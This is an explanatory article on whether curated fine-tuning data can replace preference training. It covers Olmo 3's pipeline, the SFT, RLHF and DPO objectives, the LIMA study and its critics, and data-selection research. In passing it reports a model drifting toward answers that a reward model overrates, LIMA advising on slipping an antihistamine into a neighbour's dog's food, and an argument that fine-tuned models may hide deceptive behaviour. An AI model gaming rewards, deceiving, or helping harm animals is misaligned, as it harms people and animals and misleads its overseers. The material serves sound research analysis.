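# Can curated fine-tuning data replace preference training in AI alignment?

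## What are the stages of training, and what would it mean for one to replace another?

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes how probable each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is. Developers turn it into an assistant through a series of training stages, each with its own data. Most stages work by imitation. The model trains first on ordinary text and then on example answers, and its parameters change to make that text more probable. In a later stage, developers train the model on judgements about which of two answers is better.

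Alignment here means getting the assistant to behave as its users and developers intend. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this as being helpful, honest and harmless. The paper introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, which was trained first on example answers and then on human judgements, a recipe that many later assistants followed. In 2023, a model called LIMA did well after fine-tuning on only a thousand selected examples. Researchers have since argued over how much of the later stage could be made unnecessary by carefully preparing the examples.

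### One model from start to finish

Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published the data for every training stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe several versions of the model in *Olmo 3*. The figures below are for the 32-billion-parameter version that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

**Pretraining** used 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and computer code. Each training item was a passage of up to 8,192 tokens, and the model learned to predict the next token at each position. Hardly anyone wrote these passages with a language model in mind. The developers contributed by filtering the passages, removing duplicates and deciding the mix.

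**Midtraining** kept the same target but used different text, 100 billion tokens that the developers had selected or commissioned. An item might be a mathematics problem followed by a long chain of reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 or o4-mini. A further 100 billion tokens, rich in long documents, then extended the length of text the model can handle. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) points out that the field has no standard definition of midtraining, but the word usually means a late part of training on a smaller body of better or more targeted text. Its relative size varies a good deal. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives 1 trillion tokens after 8 trillion for the Nemotron-4 models, a far larger share than Olmo 3's. This stage ends with the base model, which continues text fluently but has had no dedicated training as an assistant.

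**Supervised fine-tuning** (SFT) supplies that training through demonstrations, each of which pairs a prompt with an answer for the model to imitate. People wrote the demonstrations for OpenAI's 2022 set, which had about 13,000 training prompts. The company hired 40 contractors, who answered prompts like "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". Olmo 3's set has about 2.25 million demonstrations, and other language models wrote nearly all the answers. For a typical coding item, the model QwQ-32B wrote the reasoning and the program, and the developers kept the result only if the program passed tests written by GPT-4.1.

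**Preference training** uses a prompt with two or more answers and a record of which is better. OpenAI's contractors ranked answers produced by earlier versions of InstructGPT. Researchers call answers sampled from the model being trained "on-policy" data. For each of 200,000 prompts, Olmo 3's developers had a strong model, Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters, write the preferred answer and a weak one, Qwen 3 with 0.6 billion, write the rejected answer. They relied on the known gap between the models instead of having anyone compare the answers, so "preference data" need not record anybody's preference.

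**Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards** came last, on about 105,000 prompts. Each comes with a way of scoring answers but no answer to imitate. The model makes several attempts at each prompt. For mathematics, a program compares each result with the reference answer and returns 1 or 0; for code, it runs tests; for instructions such as a word limit, it checks the constraint. About a fifth of the prompts are general chat, which no program can mark, so another language model grades each attempt between 0 and 1. These grades are judgements of quality much like those in preference training, so the two stages overlap in practice.

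Other developers arrange the stages differently. *Rufus-Air* (2026) has eight stages after the base model, starting with SFT and ending with training on human feedback for open-ended qualities that can't be verified with a hard test. For the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence ran reinforcement learning first and finished with SFT. The team used preference pairs on only two of its small models, to stop them from getting stuck in repetitive loops. "Early" and "late" therefore describe the most common order.

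### What each stage optimises

SFT minimises the negative log-probability of the demonstrated answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the demonstrated answer, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives that answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the dataset. The demonstrated answer is the only answer in the formula. Its loss is the sum of the losses on its tokens. If the model assigns the demonstrated next token a probability of 0.5, that token contributes 0.69; at a probability of 0.01 it contributes 4.6, and at a probability of 1 it contributes 0. Pretraining applies the same loss to all the text, whereas SFT usually counts only the tokens of the assistant's answer. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), for example, lists this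 setting for its rerun of a small Olmo 2 model.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has two steps, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out compactly. Developers first fit a reward model $r_\phi(x,y)$, which gives each answer a number. They assume that the probability of a rater preferring answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

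$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns a gap of zero into 50%, a gap of one into 73% and a gap of two into 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded judgements most probable. The language model then trains to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

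that is, expected reward minus a penalty for drift. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally the SFT model, the KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from it, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The penalty exists because a reward model is reliable only on answers resembling those it was fitted to; it also keeps the answers from collapsing into a few high-scoring ones. Ettinger and colleagues dropped it from Olmo 3's reinforcement learning and report no instability, plausibly because a check on a sum stays correct however odd the answer around it.

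This objective has an exact solution, and the solution bears directly on the question of replacement:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Ideal preference training thus reweights the answers that the SFT model already gives. Suppose a prompt has one careful answer and one sloppy one, and the reward multiplies the odds of the careful answer by nine. If the SFT model gave the careful answer 10% of the time, preference training raises that to 50%. If it gave the careful answer 99% of the time, the rate rises only to about 99.9%. If it gave the careful answer once in a million times, the rate rises to about nine in a million, which is still too rare to be useful. Better demonstrations can therefore make preference training more valuable, by making good answers common enough for reweighting to matter, or less valuable, by leaving little to correct.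 Determining which effect dominates for a given model and task requires experiments.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Rearranging the solution expresses the reward as $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from that of another, which leaves a loss in the language model's own probabilities:

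$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $s_\theta(y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ is the reward that the model's probabilities imply for an answer $y$. It rises as the model makes $y more probable relative to the reference model. The loss falls as the preferred answer's reward rises relative to the rejected answer's. Pairs that the model currently orders wrongly carry the most weight in each update. Olmo 3's developers used a version of DPO, as do many open projects, because it needs no sampling from the model during training.

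With checkable rewards, the training signal comes from comparing attempts at the same prompt. Olmo 3's version subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one counts +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight fail, every attempt counts zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. So this stage, too, depends on earlier training to produce a model that sometimes succeeds.

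### What "good data" can mean

Curation means selecting, writing or rewriting training data to meet a standard, and disputes about it are often about which standard to use. A dataset can have some of three properties without the others: correct and careful answers, varied prompts, and fit, meaning that the answers show the behaviour the developer wants from the finished assistant.

FLAN and T0++ are large, varied public collections of language tasks, in which each task has a written instruction. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, InstructGPT's base model, on each collection and compared the resulting models with GPT-3 after SFT on the contractors' demonstrations. Raters preferred the T0++ model's answers in about 27% of comparisons and the FLAN model's in about 30%. The collections seem to have been a poor match for what OpenAI's customers wanted, which was mostly open-ended writing.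 Generation made up 46% of their prompts and brainstorming 11%, compared with 3.5% for classification.

Olmo 3's coding demonstrations were filtered for correctness using tests. The largest coding subset has about 467,000 items, but it includes up to 16 answers to the same prompt, so it may cover as few as 29,000 distinct problems.

Fit can also fail when nothing else is wrong. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) built demonstrations for an assistant meant to reason within Islamic ethical, theological and legal traditions. Their experts required factual accuracy, but an accurate answer could still fall short if it presented a contested scholarly position as settled or added religious references to an argument that didn't depend on them. The team kept a prompt only if at least one existing model had answered it unacceptably. This is an efficient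 way to find faults, but the resulting prompts don't represent what users ordinarily ask.

A finding that "quality beats quantity" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of the three properties the researchers changed. Cutting a dataset from 50,000 items to 1,000 by keeping the best answers may also change the mix of prompts.

### Three claims that travel together

Arguments for curation tend to slide between three claims:

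- Early data matters a great deal to how the assistant turns out.
- Little of it is needed, provided that it is good.
- A later stage, preference training in particular, can therefore be dropped.

None of these claims entails the next. Early data could matter enormously even if adding more kept helping without limit. A thousand demonstrations could provide all the benefit available from SFT, and preference training could still add as much as it did before.

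The last claim relies on what economists call substitution. Two stages are substitutes if more of one lowers the value of the other, and complements if more of one raises it. The scores in this table are invented, on a scale of 0 to 100. "PT" stands for preference training.

| Pattern | Poor SFT data | Poor SFT data + PT | Good SFT data | Good SFT data + PT | Gain from PT with poor data | Gain from PT with good data |
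|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full substitutes | 40 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Partial substitutes | 40 | 60 | 60 | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| Independent | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 10 | 10 |
| Complements | 40 | 45 | 60 | 75 | 5 | 15 |

Good SFT data alone adds at least 20 points in every row, so all four patterns support the claim that early data matters. Only full substitution supports dropping preference training at no loss. Under partial substitution, a developer might still drop it if the stage costs more than ten points are worth, but that decision would change with the price. The table doesn't test the claim about quantity because it doesn't compare datasets of different sizes. If 1,000 good demonstrations score 60 and 100,000 equally good ones score 61, a small set is enough. The same could be true in every row, though the figures in the first would be 70 and 71.

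To find out whether well-curated SFT data can replace preference training, a researcher has to train the curated model both with and without preference training. Comparing a curated model that skips preference training with a model that gets ordinary data and preference training can show that good data is valuable, but not whether it is a substitute. In the table, the curated model ties or wins this comparison every time, and its widest margin, 15 points, comes under complements, the pattern in which preference training would have helped it most.

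Even all four scores can be misleading. If good SFT data already brings a model to 97 on a test, no later stage can add more than three points, and the two stages will look like substitutes only because the score is already near the maximum. An average can also hide the one fault a stage was meant to fix, such as the loops in the K2 Team's small models.

### Costs, access and failures

Computing is the most visible cost of training, and preference training is a small part of it. Olmo 3's first 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 processors, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. The base model took about 47 of those days, and everything after it took nine. A full set of trial DPO runs took about 18 hours, although unstable hardware stretched the work over several days. Skipping DPO would have saved little computing, but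 more in data and in the labour of getting one more stage to work. Those larger savings would be greater for RLHF, which needs a separate reward model and repeated sampling.

Data prices depend on who does the work. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) paid GPT-4o about $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per preference judgement for school mathematics. For human work, they cite earlier estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per judgement. Specialist labour is slower and presumably much more expensive. Sencar and colleagues needed seven experts and about a year to produce some 2,800 demonstrations and 5,400 preference pairs. Much of that work contributed to both datasets, because the experts' finished answers could serve as the preferred half of a pair and the model answers they had rejected as the other half.

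Many teams start from a base model that someone else has released, so they cannot change its pretraining data and often cannot see it. Their main remaining choice is between demonstrations and preference data.

The stages also go wrong in different ways. SFT copies the faults in its demonstrations, which is why Olmo 3's developers removed answers that mentioned other model developers and reasoning that reflected Chinese political values. In RLHF, a model can drift towards answers that the reward model overrates, while a checkable reward covers only what the check tests. Ouyang and colleagues stated that InstructGPT reflected the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers. If curated demonstrations replaced such judgements, the assistant's standards would instead come from whoever selects and writes the demonstrations, and in a pipeline like Olmo 3's,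 other companies' models write most of them.

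## Can a thousand well-chosen examples make an assistant?

The claim that a small set of demonstrations is enough rests largely on one experiment from May 2023. In *LIMA* ("Less Is More for Alignment"), Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta, on exactly 1,000 demonstrations, with no preference training. They then asked people to compare the fine-tuned model's answers with those of the leading assistants of that spring.

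The team wanted to test what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and ability during pretraining, and alignment teaches it only which of the formats it already knows to use with a user. They reasoned that if alignment is mostly a matter of style, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to tune a base model.

The experiment tests the corollary more directly than the hypothesis. Even if a thousand examples teach a good format, further training could still add ability, and a test that mainly rewards format would not detect the gain. The hypothesis also gives no reason to prefer demonstrations to preference data, since its definition of "alignment" covers both. If training after pretraining only has to select a style, a small amount of preference training might select it just as well. Researchers later tested the hypothesis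 more directly.

### What the thousand examples were

The team took 750 examples from community websites, wrote 200 themselves and took 50 from Super-Natural Instructions, a public collection of language tasks.

| Source | Examples | Average answer (tokens) | How the team chose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 | Top-voted questions and answers, then automatic filters |
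| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 | The same |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 | A category first, then an article within it |
| Reddit's WritingPrompts forum | 150 | 274 | By hand, from the most upvoted posts |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 | 92 | One random example from each of 50 text-generation tasks, some lightly edited |
| The authors | 200 | 334 | Written for the purpose |

Stack Exchange is a network of 179 question-and-answer communities, on subjects from programming to cooking. The team discarded five niche communities and sampled the rest so that the largest didn't dominate. Within each community, they took the highest-scoring questions whose titles made sense alone, and kept the top answer if it scored at least 10. Automatic filters then removed answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, were written in the first person, or referred to other answers.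 The team selected Reddit examples by hand because Reddit users often vote for jokes over useful replies.

The authors wrote 200 examples themselves, drawing the prompts from their own interests and those of their friends. They kept a uniform tone in the answers, and in many they briefly acknowledged the question before answering it. Thirteen of the prompts were toxic or malicious to some degree, and in answering these the authors refused all or part of the request and explained why.

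These handwritten answers supplied only about a tenth of the answer text, while wikiHow's long articles supplied roughly half. Volunteers had therefore done much of the curation before the team began, through years of moderation and voting. A vote for one answer over others is a preference judgement, so although LIMA never trained on rejected answers, the choice of its Stack Exchange examples drew on many recorded human preferences.

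The LIMA team relied on human judgement again when choosing the final version of the model. They trained it for 15 passes through the data. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to the model, rose on held-out Stack Exchange answers. This is usually a sign of overtraining, but the quality of LIMA's own answers was improving at the same time. The team therefore chose a version from between the fifth and tenth passes by hand, using 50 prompts they had set aside.

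### How LIMA compared with other assistants

The main test used 300 prompts. A second group of authors wrote 230 of them, and the other 70 came from the Reddit forum AskReddit. For each prompt, the team collected one answer from LIMA and one from each of five other models. Crowd workers imagined they had asked the question, then marked which of two answers was significantly better, or that neither was.

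Four of the five comparison models were commercial: OpenAI's DaVinci003 and GPT-4, both trained with RLHF; Google's Bard; and Anthropic's Claude, trained with reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The team built the fifth, Alpaca 65B, by fine-tuning the same LLaMA model on the 52,000 automatically generated demonstrations in the Alpaca dataset.

Zhou and colleagues published the full split as a chart. The percentages below come from *MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, and agree with the totals in the LIMA paper's text.

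| Rival | LIMA better | Neither | Rival better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% |

The paper's abstract reports that LIMA's answers were "either equivalent or strictly preferred" to GPT-4's in 43% of cases, to Bard's in 58% and to DaVinci003's in 65%. Each figure adds the first two columns. Raters strictly preferred GPT-4 in the other 57% of cases, about three times as often as they preferred LIMA. "Equivalent" is also too strong, because the raters had said only that neither answer was significantly better. The LessWrong critique estimates that, under its assumptions, raters forced to choose would have preferred LIMA in 29% of comparisons with GPT-4, 34% with Claude, 45% with Bard, 54% with DaVinci003 and 64% with Alpaca.

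DaVinci003 matters most to the argument about preference training because it is the RLHF model that LIMA beat, by nine percentage points. If each of the 300 prompts counts as one independent judgement, the 95% margin of error on that lead is about ten points either way, so a tie remains plausible. LIMA's 27-point lead over Alpaca is far outside the margin of error.

The ratings look reasonably sound. On a shared sample of 50 comparisons, pairs of crowd workers agreed 82% of the time, counting half an agreement when only one of them marked a tie. The team also repeated the comparison with GPT-4 as the judge and found the same general pattern. GPT-4 rated LIMA's answer above its own 19% of the time.

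The authors also graded 50 of LIMA's answers by hand, without comparing them with another model's. They judged 25 excellent, 19 acceptable and 6 failures. But 43 of the 50 prompts had a training example with a related format, such as a letter or a request for advice. To test less familiar requests, the team added 13 prompts to the seven that had no related example. Of these 20 answers, nine were excellent and four failed. The authors concluded that LIMA seemed to generalise well, but cautioned that the sample was small. Four failures in 20 are indeed compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 6% to 44%. The two groups of authors who wrote the training and test prompts had also been in significant contact, and the paper acknowledges that this left some shared assumptions in the data.

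### The missing comparison

Zhou and colleagues took these results as strong support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, and as evidence that pretraining matters more than large-scale fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The comparisons with commercial models do not support conclusions this strong, because those models were built on different base models with different pretraining data. LIMA's advantage over DaVinci003 might have come from LLaMA's pretraining, the thousand examples, weaknesses in OpenAI's preference data, or some mixture. Its losses to GPT-4 and Claude may likewise reflect preference training, a better base model, or the millions of real user prompts that, as Zhou and colleagues point out, some of these products may have trained on.

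LIMA's two-to-one win over Alpaca 65B is the firmest result in the study because Alpaca was the only other model tested that shared its base model, LLaMA. A thousand careful demonstrations improved LLaMA more than 52,000 automatically generated ones did. This supports the claim that good data helps, but neither model had any preference training, so the comparison doesn't show what that stage would have added.

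LIMA and Alpaca therefore supply only two of the four scores needed to test whether curated data can replace preference training. Every number in the LIMA paper would be the same whether RLHF would have raised the model's share of excellent answers from 50% to 80% or left it unchanged. Other researchers have since compared models with and without preference training.

The team also did not measure the importance of pretraining, which would have required training base models of different quality on the same demonstrations. A strong base model was quite likely essential to LIMA's success, but the main comparison includes no weaker one trained on the same examples.

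### Variety, quality and quantity

To find out why such a small dataset worked, the team ran further experiments on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. They used at least 2,000 examples, because training a model of this size on 1,000 was less stable. Each model answered every test prompt five times, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, graded the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6.

To test the effect of variety, the team compared 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples with 2,000 from wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question. The model trained on Stack Exchange scored significantly higher. The team acknowledges that the two sources may differ in other ways. Length is one such difference, since the wikiHow answers in LIMA's training set were more than three times as long as those from Stack Exchange.

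To test quality, the team compared 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples with 2,000 unfiltered ones. Filtering raised the average grade by half a point. This comparison is cleaner because both sets come from the same source, but the filters changed several things at once. They raised the minimum length, removed answers written in the first person, and favoured answers with many votes. Any of these changes could account for part of the gain.

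Length may be an important part of what makes a training example useful. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues took the 1,000 examples with the longest answers from standard datasets. According to two automated judges, GPT-4 and PaLM-2, models trained on these examples consistently beat models trained on LIMA's hand-picked set. Automated judges may favour long answers, so this doesn't prove that length makes an answer better, but it suggests that a simple rule can match much of what careful selection achieved on this kind of test.

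**Quantity.** Lastly, the team trained on increasingly large samples of filtered Stack Exchange data, but performance levelled off despite up to a 16-fold increase in examples. They concluded that the variety of prompts matters, so long as the answers stay good, and that the number of examples alone may not.

The plateau is a narrower finding than that. All the extra data came from one website, whose answers share a style, so the model may have had little new to learn from the later examples. The grading also limited what the team could detect. They instructed GPT-3.5 Turbo to give a 5 to a detailed and insightful answer with poor organisation, and to require headings, bullet points or numbered lists for a 6. None of the six score descriptions mentions whether the answer is true, so a model that got more facts or calculations right thanks to the additional data might have shown no gain. Within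 months, *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (2023) reported steady improvement from adding high-quality data, and none from adding low-quality data.

Even taken at face value, a plateau means only that more data was no better, not that less was better, as the phrase "less is more" implies. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a teaching text, still credits LIMA with improving generalisation by focusing on a smaller set of examples. In the LIMA study, the small set beat a larger one only when the larger one was also of lower quality.

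### Thirty conversations and six formats

Each of the original 1,000 examples contained a single exchange. When the team tested LIMA in ten live conversations, it often referred back sensibly to earlier messages, but 15 of its 42 replies failed, and in six conversations it stopped following the user's requests within three exchanges.

The team then gathered 30 dialogues, writing ten and adapting 20 from Stack Exchange comment threads. They fine-tuned LLaMA again on all 1,030 examples and repeated the ten conversations from the same opening prompts. Failures fell to one in 46 replies, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. The new model did significantly better in seven of the conversations and tied in the other three.

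They saw a similar effect on a smaller scale while building the original dataset. An early version of the model, trained on 994 examples, had trouble with prompts that specified the answer's structure. When asked for a coffee-shop marketing plan with five named parts, it wrote a plausible plan under its own headings. The team added six examples with formatting constraints, none of them a marketing plan, and the next version followed the requested structure.

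These results are the best fit for the superficial alignment hypothesis. Thirty dialogues can hardly teach a model what a conversation is, so most of the ability must already have been there. But the results also weaken the idea that a thousand examples are generally enough. LIMA's first thousand left out multi-turn conversation, which almost every user of an assistant needs, and the model handled it badly until the developers added examples of it. Each repair took only a few examples, but someone first had to notice the fault and know what a good answer would look like.

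### Safety, and the dispute over what LIMA proved

Thirty of the test prompts were potentially sensitive. LIMA responded safely to 24 of them (80%) after training on just 13 examples of this kind. Ten of the thirty had malicious intent, and LIMA responded safely to six of those. It refused a request for a celebrity's address but did worse when the intent was only implied. One user complained of a neighbour's barking dog and asked what to slip into its food that would look natural. LIMA recommended an antihistamine and gave guidelines for using it.

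The LessWrong critique focuses on this part of the study. Its author objects that the team never gave the same 30 prompts to GPT-4, Claude or Bard, so there is nothing to compare the 80% figure with. The team also supplied most of the test prompts, and people tend to be bad at finding flaws in their own systems. The critique's broader complaint is that the team relied on ratings of helpfulness and ran none of the standard tests of knowledge, truthfulness or harmful behaviour. Nobody would want to release a chatbot that abuses the user one time in ten, but it would do well by LIMA's measure if its answers were slightly better on average.

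The critique that RLHF was meant to prevent such failures, not to win preference contests, is only half right. Helpfulness was one of the aims of InstructGPT's RLHF, so a contest of helpfulness fairly tests part of the method's purpose, though not all of it.

One commenter below the critique calls it "a bit overstated" and makes the best case for LIMA. The commenter argues that human evaluation is generally better than most benchmarks, whose questions may be badly designed or have leaked into training data. The commenter adds that GPT-4 was the best model available, so competing with it at all was an achievement for a model fine-tuned on a thousand examples. Another commenter says that some of the tests the critique asks for measure ability, which alignment training seldom improves.

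The reply successfully defends LIMA as a good assistant for its time, made with remarkably little fine-tuning data. But if GPT-4 is an unfair comparison because so much else about it was different, then so is DaVinci003, and beating it can't show that RLHF was unnecessary. The reply also doesn't answer the safety objection, since running 30 more prompts through each rival model would have taken little effort.

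The critique also makes a theoretical argument against the superficial alignment hypothesis. A base model has learned to predict text from all kinds of writers, including deceptive ones, and a deceptive writer could have produced every harmless answer in a small dataset and then turned harmful. Fine-tuning on good examples therefore can't rule out such behaviour, whereas RLHF might, because it trains the model to do something other than predict text. A commenter objects that the hypothesis was never meant to rule anything out. The critique's author replies that, under its corollary, a small dataset can tune a model "sufficiently", but concedes that the LIMA paper doesn't define the word, so safe replies 80% of the time might count.

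The argument doesn't separate fine-tuning on demonstrations from preference training as cleanly as its author hopes. A deceptive writer could also have behaved well in every comparison in a finite set of preference data. Ideal preference training only reweights the SFT model's answers, so it can make a harmful answer much rarer but not impossible. Experiments are needed to determine whether it makes such answers rarer than good demonstrations do.

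Zhou and colleagues wrote that LIMA was less robust than commercial products, and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often produce a weak answer. Their main comparison used only one answer per prompt, so it was unlikely to measure this. Failures that look infrequent on such a test add up in use. At the 12% failure rate in their hand-graded sample, someone who asks ten questions has about a 72% chance of getting at least one bad answer, assuming failures are independent.

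Their other reservation was that writing varied prompts and careful answers in a consistent style took considerable mental effort, and they expected it to be hard to scale up. A developer who needed the same care across several languages, specialist subjects and many kinds of misuse would have to write far more than 200 answers, and no site like Stack Exchange exists for much of that material.

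## When does more fine-tuning data still help?

Writing careful demonstrations by hand is slow, so in 2023 researchers began using programs to select them from large existing pools. The programs scored every demonstration in a pool, and the researchers fine-tuned models on the ones with the highest scores. Some of these small selections produced better models than the full pool did, while others did no better than a random sample. On some skills, especially mathematics, models kept improving well past the few thousand examples at which LIMA's grades had levelled off.

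### Choosing examples by score

In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) filtered Alpaca's 52,002 demonstrations, many of which contain wrong or irrelevant answers. They had ChatGPT score each one for accuracy from 0 to 5 and kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5. They then fine-tuned LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on these, using the same settings as Alpaca's developers. On all four sets of test prompts, GPT-4 preferred the filtered models' answers to those of models trained on the full dataset. It also preferred them to the answers of models trained on 9,000 randomly chosen demonstrations. Three people compared the larger filtered and full-data models on 160 prompts, and the filtered one won 63, lost 33 and tied the rest.

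The advantage almost disappears on tests with fixed right answers. The filtered models led the full-data models by less than a point on three such tests. On the fourth, MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many academic subjects, the full-data models led by about two points at both model sizes. Models trained on all 9,000 good examples also beat models trained on 3,000 or 6,000 of them. So although *AlpaGasus* belongs to the "less is more" literature, its results suggest that removing bad demonstrations and adding good ones both help.

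When ChatGPT scores examples one at a time, it gives most of them similar scores. To get finer distinctions, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, had ChatGPT rewrite each of 2,000 seed examples five times, making the request more complex or the answer better at each step, and then score all six versions side by side. They trained a small LLaMA model to predict these scores, which made it inexpensive to score a whole pool. Their method, DEITA, selects examples from the highest score down and skips any that are too similar to one already selected.

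The team tested each ingredient separately by choosing 6,000 examples from each of two pools and fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on them. GPT-4 then graded the models' answers out of ten on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations. With a pool of 300,000 fairly good examples, the model trained on a random selection scored 5.84, and the one trained on examples chosen by the quality scorer scored 6.19. The scorer helped more with a weaker pool of 100,000, which had more poor examples to remove, raising the score from 4.93 to 5.67.

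Choosing the longest answers scored 5.65 in the weaker pool, almost as much as the trained scorer. Scoring examples one at a time, the *AlpaGasus* approach, had worked on another dataset months earlier but did worse than random choice in both pools. However, to save money, Liu and colleagues let it choose from only 50,000 examples in each pool.

DEITA also gives an early hint that preference training still helps after fine-tuning on curated data. Mistral 7B, an open base model, scored 7.22 on MT-Bench after SFT on 6,000 selected demonstrations, and 7.55 after further training with DPO on 10,000 preference pairs. Testing whether curation reduced the gain from DPO would require the same two scores for a model fine-tuned on uncurated demonstrations.

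### Random choice from very large pools

Pools of 50,000 to 300,000 examples are small by current standards. Olmo 3's finished set, for example, holds over two million. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested six selection methods on two larger pools. OpenHermes 2.5 has over a million demonstrations from 16 sources, and the English part of WildChat has about 440,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT. All six methods score examples without using a stronger model, so *AlpaGasus* and DEITA were not included. Each method chose 10,000 examples, and the team compared the resulting models with models trained on five random draws of the same size.

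No selection method reliably beat random choice. With Llama 3 8B and OpenHermes, the five random draws averaged between 51.6 and 54.0 across the tasks, and the best method scored 53.5. The worst, which picked the examples the model predicted least well, scored 47.6. Significance tests found no method better than random, but they pooled scores from tasks of very different difficulty and could easily have missed a gain of a point or two. The averages are better evidence, and most fall within or below the range of the random draws.

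The team concluded that variety matters more than quality. In support, they sorted the pool into clusters of similar examples and applied the scores within each cluster, so that no one type could crowd out the rest. This raised the hardest-to-predict rule's result from 47.6 to 52.5, though two of the eight combinations of method and model got slightly worse. Random choice keeps the pool's variety, which helps explain why it is hard to beat. But the scores that lost to it were poor measures of quality. One favoured short instructions, averaging 42 tokens, and another favoured long answers to simple requests. The experiment shows that variety matters more than these scores, but doesn't establish that it matters more than correct and careful answers.

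Elaborate selection can also take a lot of computing time. One of the six methods needed five to seven days on eight processors. In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) report that selection can cost more than fine-tuning on the full dataset, with marginal gains or none.

A selection method does much better when it is given examples of the task the developer cares about. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) selected from a pool of 5.8 million demonstrations. Their best method, RDS+, needs a few dozen to a few hundred examples of the target task. It runs the base model on each target example and each candidate in the pool, then averages the model's internal activations over each text to get a list of numbers that represents it. The method then cycles through the target examples, adding the most similar unchosen candidate for each.

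When Ivison and colleagues chose 10,000 examples for each of seven tasks, RDS+ averaged 50.5 and balanced random selection averaged 41.1. When they chose a single all-purpose set of 326,000 examples, RDS+ averaged 50.9, balanced random selection 47.5, and a mixture put together by hand 49.5. Training on all 5.8 million examples scored within 0.1 of the all-purpose RDS+ set, so the other 94% of the pool added nothing on average on these tests. They also found that most rival methods did worse than random selection at this scale, which agrees with Xia and colleagues.

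The advantage of RDS+ over random selection depends on choosing the right target. With a newer pool and Llama 3.1 8B, RDS+ scored 76.1 when its target examples resembled the tests, while random selection scored 74.7. With difficult chat prompts as the target, the RDS+ average dropped to 67.3, about seven points below random. The model did better at chat but much worse at answering questions about a passage or in several languages. RDS+ measures fit with the target more than general quality, and a developer who wants one assistant for every purpose has no single target to give it.

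### A theory of when to discard data

Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, worked out when throwing data away should help, for a model simple enough to solve exactly. Each example is a point $x$ drawn from a bell-shaped cloud in many dimensions, and its true label is + or − according to the side of a flat boundary on which it lies. The training labels come from an imperfect source, the generator, whose boundary is tilted relative to the true one. If $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between the two boundaries, the generator mislabels a fraction

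$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\rho$$

of the points. A tilt of 18 degrees gives 10% wrong labels. A pruner with a boundary of its own then decides which examples to keep. It can keep the hard ones, which lie near its boundary, or the easy ones, which lie far from it.

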